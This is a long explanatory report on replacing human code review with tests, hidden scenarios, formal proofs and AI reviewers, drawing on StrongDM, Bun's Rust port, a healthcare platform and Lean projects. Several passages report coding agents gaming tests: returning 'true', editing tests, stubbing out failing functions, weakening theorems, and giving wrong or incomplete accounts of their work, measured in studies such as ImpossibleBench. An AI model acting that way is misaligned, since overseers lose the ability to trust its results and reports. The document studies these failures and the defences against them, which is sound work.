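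Returning to full review also takes enough reviewers. A company that has kept only enough doctors to check a weekly sample can't check 400 prescriptions a week without making them rush. It needs to be able to stop the AI from prescribing, or make patients wait, until it has enough doctors to check the work properly.

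## Can validating the outcome replace reading the code?

Programmers rely on the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their source code, but almost no one reads those instructions. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe the checks that replaced reading them as it became impractical. Researchers proved some compilers correct, tested compilers on standard sets of programs, and later gave the same random programs to several compilers to see whether the results agreed. If people could stop reading machine code, they might also be able to stop reading source code.

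Ferris and Bonilla point out that the comparison with compilers has limits. A compiler starts from a precise program, while a coding agent has to guess what a loosely worded request means. An agent can also edit the tests that are supposed to check its work. But outcome validation can be imperfect and still be better than reading the code. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who were free to read the code fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. A good automatic test catches the same fault every time, no matter how many changes it has to check.

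### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's agents started cheating on tests early on. McCarthy recalls them writing code that just returned "true", which passes any narrow test that expects that answer. An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code did.

The team turned to scenarios, which describe how somebody would use the software from start to finish. For the online shop, one might describe a customer who pays, notices an old address on the order, corrects it before dispatch and expects the parcel at the new address. StrongDM often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. Machine learning researchers similarly withhold some data from training to test whether a model has learned anything general. Willison compares the method to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

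Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents whose responses vary from run to run, so the team can't compare each result with one fixed answer. Instead, an AI model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. The satisfaction score is the percentage of runs, across all scenarios, that pass.

An average like this can hide a serious fault. The shop could score 97% because every scenario fails occasionally, or because refunds always fail and everything else works. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate score for each scenario. And if no scenario includes a customer with two open orders, repeating the runs will not show what happens to that customer.

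The judge also makes mistakes. Stanford Law School objects that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so both may miss the same thing. Suppose 95% of runs satisfy the user, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the good runs and wrongly accepts 40% of the bad ones. The score would be 95.1%, almost exactly the true figure. If an update then cut the true figure to 80%, the score would fall only to 86.4%. If the update introduced a fault that the judge never recognizes, the score would not fall. McCarthy gives neither the score that StrongDM requires before a release nor the judge's error rate.

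### Working copies of other companies' services

StrongDM's product manages people's access to services such as Slack and Google Drive, so a realistic test has to involve those services. The live services limit how many requests a customer can make and may treat thousands of simulated users as an attack. The team therefore had agents build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets.

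According to Willison, an agent receives a service's public documentation and writes a self-contained program that answers requests as the service would. It can then add a simple visual interface. Jay Taylor, who created these copies, required each one to be fully compatible with the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with the service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

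The copies let StrongDM run thousands of scenarios an hour. In the Slack copy that Willison saw, simulated new employees who would soon need access to various systems introduced themselves. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

However, a copy is only as reliable as the comparison with the original service. A team that stops finding differences may have missed some it never looked for, just as a reviewer who finds no errors in a sample may have missed errors elsewhere. If the agents misread the documentation in the same way when they built the copy and the product, the product will work with the copy but fail with the real service. The copy may also become outdated if the provider changes the service.

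The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI has room to improve. Willison calculated that spending at that rate could add $20,000 a month per engineer, which made him far less interested in the approach.

### Bun's move to Rust

The port of Bun is a better-documented success. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory mistakes. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks it would have taken three engineers about a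 year.

This job suited outcome validation unusually well. The old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation, and because Bun's tests were written in a third language, the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed on the project's test servers, and two days later 23 did. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, after checking that the tests were really running and none had been skipped.

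By July 8, users and developers had found 19 things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. All 19 have since been fixed, and Sumner explains four of them.

| Mistake in the translation | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions | Live updating of web pages broke in some projects |
| Rust rejected a leftover byte that the old code had ignored | Bun crashed when reading certain text data |
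| An agent left a temporary value in place | The limit on long filenames fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached it |
| The new code processed color markers after inserting names instead of before | A screen listed the package "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr" |

Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. But it includes only those that people had noticed in under two months, before the first stable release. The four examples show that a very large test suite can miss faults involving odd input, a very large project or a particular combination of tools, as well as a cosmetic slip. The odd-input fault didn't occur in the version that developers use for debugging.

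Other kinds of checking found more problems. The team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed the problems these found, though Sumner doesn't say how many there were. It also continuously tested Bun's parsers, which interpret files, on generated input. This led to about 15 proposed fixes over 100 billion runs.

The new version has worked well in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it on June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that the copy of Claude Code on his computer contained the unreleased version. Prisma, a software company that was launching a hosting service, found that the new version handled its workload better than the existing stable release, but added that people still needed to audit and review the translated code. The new version's stable release came on August 20. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues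 (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that the team had also added 1,517 tests written for Node.js, the older program that Bun imitates. Tests from another project are particularly useful because they aren't based on the assumptions of Bun's own developers or agents.

The port doesn't show that tests alone would have been enough, because AI reviewers also checked every change and Sumner read much of the code alongside the original. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating the port. Most software work adds something new, so there is no older version to compare it with.

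### Passed tests and approved plans as shortcuts

Developers who use agents have started to rely on outcomes without a system as thorough as StrongDM's. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The researchers found four kinds of oversight work.

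| Kind of oversight | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before the task | Blocking the agent from deleting certain things |
| Co-planning | Before the agent writes code | Drafting a plan together and splitting up the task |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Reading its log and stopping it |
| Post hoc review | Afterwards | Reading the changes and running tests |

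The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They found the results hard to review, since they had not written the code and an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others. One developer described having to review everything again after each correction.

Many developers took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One explained that test results were easier to review than the code, so the agent had to run the tests and show the results. Another thought that people could ignore the code altogether and let an AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed, as long as the specification captured exactly what was wanted and they took full responsibility for the tests. This is close to StrongDM's approach, but those conditions are hard to meet.

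Developers also treated an approved plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. But the agent may depart from the plan. Another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the same project. A person can judge from the plan whether the intended approach is sensible, but somebody or something still has to compare the plan with the code.

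The other two shortcuts were skimming the agent's output for anything odd and trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit." In a case like this, reading the code probably reveals little that trying the feature wouldn't, because the reader can't tell good code from bad.

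Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They didn't measure how many faults got through, and agents have improved a great deal since the interviews. One developer still approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked.

### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which software researchers call a test oracle. Many programs have no oracle that is both practical and reliable, and this is known as the test oracle problem. Bun's old version was an excellent oracle for the new version. The shop can check its sales tax against examples that an accountant has worked out by hand. But only people can decide whether its checkout page is easy to use, and an AI judge can only estimate what they would think.

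A test can fail correct code as well as pass faulty code. One of Bun's tests gave it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message, because the old version couldn't handle that many. The new version used less memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

The more dangerous mistake is a test that accepts a wrong answer. If the agent that ignored refunds in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had then written a test from its own code, it could easily have recorded the wrong total as the expected one. Ferris and Bonilla cite research in which models that saw incorrect code wrote tests that were substantially less accurate and found fewer bugs. It is therefore safer to write the tests from the specification before the code exists, or to have a separate agent write them without seeing the code.

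When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can sometimes check a relationship between answers. For example, a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. This check would miss an error that affects both amounts equally, such as converting every amount at last year's exchange rate.

### Passing without doing the work

Code can pass a correct test without doing its job. When Sumner asked for every part of the new Bun to compile, some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't work. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours.

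*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents game tests. The researchers altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. When the researchers hid the tests, this cheating almost disappeared, which supports StrongDM's decision to hide its scenarios. Companies have replaced the models in that study several times since, so the 76% is a poor guide to current agents.

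Tests can miss problems even when agents cannot see them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review agents' fixes for real bugs as if deciding whether to accept them. The agents had not seen the tests their fixes had to pass. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected some human fixes that the projects had accepted.

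The maintainers objected to some fixes because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and to others because the code quality was poor, so the half they rejected were not all defective. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Still, a project that accepted every fix that passed would have ended up with a lot of code its maintainers didn't want.

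People who judge outcomes also depend on the agent's reports about its own work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanations for its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and sounded too confident for anyone to notice. Omissions can mislead just as badly. If the file with the refund tests was missing and the agent didn't mention it, "all tests passed" could be true even though refunds hadn't been tested.

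### A healthcare platform and its monitors

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study had no formal training in software, so she could only judge outcomes. Coding agents built a platform for a healthcare practice that she could not have written. It helped with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and in the background it controlled access, made backups and ran audits. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

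She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The change then went through the project's tests and a review by a second agent, and then to staging, a private version of the system where she could try it out. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and file permissions kept the agents away from the practice's real data. At the start of each session, the agent reread a rulebook that included lessons she had approved after earlier failures.

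Staging worked well for anything she could see, because she could open a page or go through a scheduling task and decide whether it did what she wanted. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had run to the end, so she relied on other software for these. That software falsely reassured her in several ways.

Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. A backup program can start and finish on time and still produce a file that nobody can restore. In another case, an audit stopped running, and the lack of reported failures looked like good news. One report calculated its pass rate using only the checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks return a result and 88 pass, such a report shows 98%, although only 88% of all 100 checks passed.

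The worst incident came from a monitor that classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. This could happen because the monitor had permission to make repairs itself. If it had only sent a warning, the operator could have investigated first.

An experienced programmer reading the code might well have noticed that the report left out missing checks, since the mistake is in how it calculates one number. Reading the code would have been less help in finding out whether last night's backup could be restored, because somebody has to restore it to know.

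The researchers also compared the platform's checks with four outside lists of security concerns and legal requirements that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks addressed 69 of the 84 items. This is quite impressive for someone without training, although the lists are public and the agents' models may have learned from them. The result also shows only that a check existed for each of those 69 items, and a check can exist without working, as the backup monitors did.

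The study covers one operator and one platform, and it doesn't count defects or establish that the system was secure. The operator also helped create the process under study, which could have made the account too favorable. The account is useful mainly for the failures it reports, which the project's records document and which she had little reason to invent.

### What ordinary use reveals and hides

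Trying a product is a good way to find out whether its main features work, how fast it is and whether people can follow it. It can also reveal problems that are easy to miss when reading the code, such as a memory leak caused by a missing line. Sumner's team ran a program that packaged the same project 2,000 times in a row. The old version of Bun failed to release about three megabytes of memory each time and ended up using 6,745 megabytes, while the new version leveled off at about 609.

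Ordinary use is much less informative about four other properties.

| Property | Why a fault can stay hidden | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Honest users don't try to break in | Attack the system deliberately |
| Recoverability | Nobody needs the backup until something fails | Restore it on a separate machine |
| Maintainability | Badly organized code can still give right answers | Make a later change and see how hard it is |
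| Rare cases | Few users encounter them | Test extreme, random or very large inputs |

The shop's address feature could pass every scenario and still let customers type in someone else's order number and redirect that person's parcel. A scenario about a customer correcting their own address would miss this flaw, because security depends on everything the software should refuse to do. A person reading the code would have a fair chance of noticing that it never checks who owns the order. A tester who sets out to misuse the feature would also find the flaw quickly. Outcome validation can therefore catch some security flaws, but only if somebody thinks to test for the misuse.

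Maintainability is the hardest quality to judge from behavior. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to change a font size in an agent's code and spent quite a while working out how the code was organized. Bun's critics have similar worries about the port. Shortly before the stable release, Piirainen pointed in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* to repeatedly missed release dates, more than 5,000 open pull requests and the large amount of code marked "unsafe", where Rust's memory checks don't fully apply. Sumner puts the unsafe code at about 4% of the total and expects the share to fall. The delays and the backlog may mean that the code is difficult to work with, or simply that agents now propose more changes than the team can handle.

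A team that expects agents to do all future maintenance could argue that the code needn't be easy for people to follow, but agents would still need to be able to change it without breaking something else. The team could measure this by tracking how long similar changes take and how often they cause new faults, but a decline would take months to notice, and by then there would be a lot of code to repair.

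### Planted faults and missing checks

Hidden scenarios lose some of their value each time a team uses them. Telling an agent that the refund scenario failed gives it information about that scenario, and after enough rounds it may write code that fits the hidden set without working more generally. A team can limit this by replacing scenarios regularly and reserving a few for use only before a release, never for feedback.

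It also has to find out whether its checks can detect failures. The healthcare operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She deliberately recreated particular failures and confirmed that the corresponding checks then failed. For a backup monitor, that would mean damaging a test backup to see whether the monitor raised the alarm. Mutation testing automates this by making many small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and rerunning the tests after each one. Tests that still pass when refunds are added instead of subtracted aren't checking the refund calculation.

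A team can also plant faults to estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose it plants 20, and its checks find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 are about three-quarters of the total, so there were about 40 and 10 remain. Real faults are often subtler than planted ones, so more than 10 probably remain. Even if the checks had found all 20 planted faults, they could still be missing nearly 14% of faults of that kind, by the same calculation as for a short run of clean samples.

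Missing results are simpler to fix. A team can keep a list of every check that should run and report how many passed, failed or returned nothing. It should treat a check that returned nothing as a failure until somebody explains it. The list has to be somewhere the coding agents can't edit, or an agent could improve the result by removing a check. Sumner did a version of this by confirming that the tests were running and publishing how many ran on each of three systems. A reader who knows that 60,624 tests ran last week will ask why if only 58,000 run today.

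These measures don't require anyone to read the product's code, but they take time and some understanding of what could go wrong. The healthcare operator had to learn what each monitor observed before she could tell how much to rely on its reports. A formal proof can rule out some faults for every possible input, but only those that violate properties somebody has stated precisely.

### Releasing to a few users first

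Some faults will pass every check, so teams often release a change to a small share of users and watch for problems. Bun's port went out this way, first as a preview for volunteers, then inside Claude Code, and only in August as a stable release for everyone.

Suppose the shop handles ten million orders a year, or about 27,400 a day, and lets 1% of them, about 274, use the new address feature on the first day. If a fault in the feature affects one order in 100, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 274 orders will go wrong, and on average about three will. A full release would spoil about 274 orders that day. If the fault affects one order in 1,000, the chance of seeing it on the first day falls to 24%, and for one in 100,000 it is 0.3%. A gradual release therefore protects well against common faults but very little against rare ones, unless the shop continues it for much longer.

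Somebody also has to recognize that an order has gone wrong. A crash is easy to detect, but the shop may not learn that a parcel went to the wrong house until the customer complains a week later. If the shop expands the release from 1% of orders to all of them after a day without visible problems, it will do so before the first complaint arrives.

When a fault appears, the shop can roll back to the previous version. This makes unread code tolerable for much ordinary work, since a mistake that lasts ten minutes and has no lasting effects does little harm. But a rollback restores only the program. It can't recall an email, make exposed customer records private again or bring back addresses that the new version has overwritten. If the shop keeps every old address for a month, it can at least restore the overwritten ones, provided that someone has tested the restoration before the feature goes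 live.

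## Can a formal proof take the place of human review?

Testing and gradual release can both miss a fault that affects one order in 100,000. A formal proof can rule out such a fault because it covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that people use a computer for it. A program is a precise object, so people can prove theorems about programs just as they can about numbers.

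### A small program that checks huge proofs

Checking a formal proof is mechanical, even when finding it took great ingenuity. Each step has to follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. In Lean, the proof language most popular with mathematicians, a small program called the kernel applies these rules. It rejects any proof with a wrong step, whether a professor or an AI wrote it. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore accept a proof that no person has read.

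The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. According to de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the "disproof" also passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda, which had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

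Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects that, as far as he knows, no independent checker has ever caught a false proof that a kernel had passed. That is a fair description of the record, but the latest version of nanoda, an independent checker, would have rejected Kumar's proof, because nanoda's own bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

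### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what somebody intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the possibility of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to people to check for one.

Suppose the shop asks an agent for a routine that sorts prices, along with a proof that the result is always in order. The agent could supply a routine that always returns an empty list, and the proof would be valid because an empty list has no prices out of order. Some obvious fixes to the requirement also fail, as the table shows for the prices 3, 1 and 3.

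| What the result must satisfy | A wrong result that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| It is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

The last version requires, for every list *x* and every value *v*, that sort(*x*) is in order and that

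count(*v*, sort(*x*)) = count(*v*, *x*)

Only one result can meet both conditions, because the counts determine which prices appear and there is only one way to put them in order. But the routine could still be too slow to be useful. If it tried every arrangement until it found the right one, sorting 20 prices could take more than two quintillion attempts.

The reader also has to check the definitions and assumptions. If the agent has defined "in order" so that every list qualifies, the theorem will look right and mean almost nothing. A proof that assumes no two prices are equal doesn't cover lists with repeated prices. Lean also allows the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so people need to confirm that the finished work doesn't depend on one.

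Some mistakes in a statement get noticed because the statement can't be proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, and so impossible to prove, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake in the sorting example is more dangerous because it makes the statement too easy to prove.

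### Fermat in 11 days, finite simple groups in 24

Before AI could do this work, people translated proofs into formal language by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Two projects in 2026 were far larger and took weeks. They formalized the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries.

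| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Original proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages |
| Formal proof | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Statement to read | One line, using standard definitions | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line goal, while agents wrote and proved the 29,511 theorems leading to it and checked one another's statements. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved, and the lemma turned out to be false as written. Errors like this waste time but can't make the final theorem false, because Lean's kernel rejects any proof of a false lemma. A poor definition along the way can't change what the theorem means either, because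 its statement uses only terms from Mathlib, a library that experts have checked.

Anthropic's team recompiled everything from source. A tool called comparator then confirmed that the final statement matched one in a separate file and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel. Nanoda also accepted the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself. His machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

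The statement of the classification is much harder to check. It depends on definitions of 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the agents' definitions. At 150 lines an hour, the rate of Fagan's inspections, reading the 5,600 lines would take about 37 hours, although mathematical definitions are probably slower to read than ordinary code. Reading the whole proof at that rate would take one person more than 140 years of full-time work.

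Buzzard considers the proof by far the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. If the agents had defined one of the exceptional groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad, like the condition that allowed an empty list, could leave the theorem true but weaker than it looks.

The project also exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, along with many minor slips. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Its published proof was wrong, although Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem itself is true.

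### A valid proof of something else

A formal proof can also be valid but prove less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that in about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

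Even when the formal and written theorems match, their proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof establishes its own theorem, but it doesn't follow the written proof, so it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. People or AI could still translate most texts well, but this limit means that somebody has to compare the two versions.

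Software has the same problem if an agent proves something about a simplified model of a program and then releases the program itself. The proof has to apply to the code that runs, or a second proof has to show that what was proved about the model also holds for that code.

### A proof checker written and proved by Claude

One of the most demanding programs that agents have verified is itself a proof checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they all hold in some set-theoretic model. A contradiction can't hold in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof that 0 = 1. The theorem assumes that the set theory is itself consistent.

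A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting condition, so the evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. It checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians also used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

The proof doesn't cover Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into machine code, or Lean's runtime, the supporting software con-leche needs while running. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct, but in April 2026 commenters on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory error in it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so running both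 checkers gives good protection against such faults.

A proof checker suits this approach unusually well because logic already defines what it must never do. The project also had an expert in charge, Breitner, who spent several weeks on a different design before abandoning it as too slow. Most companies have neither an exact definition of what their software should do nor someone like Breitner to supervise the proof.

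For narrower questions, automatic proof is already routine. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions that Amazon runs an automatic solver a billion times a day in the security controls for its cloud storage. The solver handles only questions written in a simple logical language, but nobody has to write a proof.

Large proofs need maintenance. According to Claude's own assessment of the Fermat project, which Anthropic published, moving to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files, and 5,672 files needed individual repairs. A complete build took almost six hours. Ordinary programs need far smaller proofs, but a team that changes its code many times a day would have to keep repairing them.

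### What the shop can and can't state

The shop could state the rule that an address may change only if the request comes from the account that placed the order and the parcel has not shipped. A proof that the software follows this rule would rule out the flaw that lets customers redirect someone else's parcel by typing in another order number. The proof would cover every order number and every sequence of requests, so nobody would have to think of the attack first.

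The proof would not help if a thief had the customer's password, or if the warehouse recorded a dispatch an hour late, because these are facts outside the program. The rule might also be wrong. Someone who receives a gift may have a good reason to correct the address, but a program that follows the rule perfectly would block the change.

Some requirements are hard to state. Ferris and Bonilla give the example of "a pretty website". The shop could formally require a minimum text size and a certain contrast between text and background. But a page can meet both and still be ugly or confusing, so somebody has to look at it.

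### How programmers came to trust compilers

Programmers stopped reading machine code long before they could prove that a compiler was correct. FORTRAN compilers began translating formulas into machine code in the 1950s. In 1967, John McCarthy and James Painter published a correctness proof for a compiler that handled only arithmetic expressions. Practical compilers needed testing, and in 1973 Frances Holberton and Elizabeth Parker of the US National Bureau of Standards issued a set of FORTRAN test programs that anyone could run on their own compiler.

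In 1998, Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation, which checks each translation against its source instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. In 2009, Xavier Leroy described CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves what a program does. Translation validation is probably the closest precedent for agents' work, because it doesn't require the translator to be reliable. An agent could likewise supply a new proof with every change.

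Random differential testing helped show how useful such a proof is. If two compilers give different results for the same random program, at least one is wrong, so testers don't need to know the right answer beforehand. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers this way for three years and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning, but they found errors in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover.

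Most programmers still use compilers that have no such proof. They trust these compilers largely because millions of people run the same one for years, and a bug fix for one user helps everyone. An agent's new program doesn't have that history, even if the agent itself has a good record.

### Guessed intent and altered statements

An agent tends to fill gaps in a request with guesses, whereas a compiler usually reports an error if part of a program is missing. Given the request "let customers correct their address", an agent may guess how to handle gifts, split deliveries and parcels already on their way. If the agent also writes the formal statement, the same guess can end up in both the statement and the code, and the proof will succeed even if the guess is wrong. People therefore need to read the statement even if they never look at the code.

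An agent can weaken the theorem it is supposed to prove, or one of the definitions, just as it can edit its own tests. Where somebody might cheat, Lean's reference manual recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted place and use the tool comparator to check that the proof matches it. One project did this in July 2026 for the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important part of the classification of finite simple groups. According to the project's page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, the organizers of a public benchmark had written the statement independently, and comparator checked the project's proof against it.

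This protection is weaker if the statement leaves a definition for the agent to fill in. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir gives the example of someone who wants to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks the agent for an equivalent statement. The agent could answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof of equivalence would be valid but trivial.

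## Can AI systems review the work in people's place?

Proofs and tests leave a lot for a reader to judge, such as whether an agent guessed correctly how to handle gifts and split deliveries. Many teams now have another AI system do some of this review. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's figures that Copilot has completed more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

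Teams arrange AI review in several ways.

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Fresh copy | A new session of the model that wrote the code reads it without the earlier conversation |
| Different model | A model from another family or company reads the code |
| Panel | Several AI reviewers work separately, then vote or pass their findings to an agent that combines them |
| Critic | An AI system lists possible faults, and a person decides what to do about them |

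A fresh copy of the model reviews the code without the reasoning that produced it, but it has the same training and may misunderstand the same things. A different model might avoid some of those mistakes. Only the critic arrangement still has a person review every change.

### From critics to automatic reviewers

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) was an early test of using one AI model to critique another's work. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. To create training examples, people planted bugs in code and described them as a reviewer would. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone.

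By late 2025, OpenAI was using AI review much more widely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an OpenAI model reviews every pull request inside the company and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The coding agent and the reviewer are the same Codex model. *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (ZenML, 2025) adds that the system reviews over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and that OpenAI developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Developers evidently find many of the comments helpful, but these figures don't measure how many defects the reviewer misses.

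### What AI reviewers find and miss

To measure how many bugs reviewers miss, researchers need code changes with known bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such changes from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half were reported later. Each AI reviewer received the original change without being told that it contained a bug, and could explore the project and run its code. It ranked its findings by severity, and the researchers counted a bug as found if it was among the top five.

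| AI reviewer | Found, of bugs people had caught | Found, of bugs people had missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took just under ten minutes. The best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so these figures probably understate what current reviewers can do.

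The benchmark can't show whether Opus 5 is better than a person, because the researchers chose half of the bugs from those that people had found, which set people's score at exactly 50%. The benchmark does show that people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were relatively better at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems.

AI reviewers usually looked in the right file but often missed the bug. Those using the six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Scores were also up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from one company's private code, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

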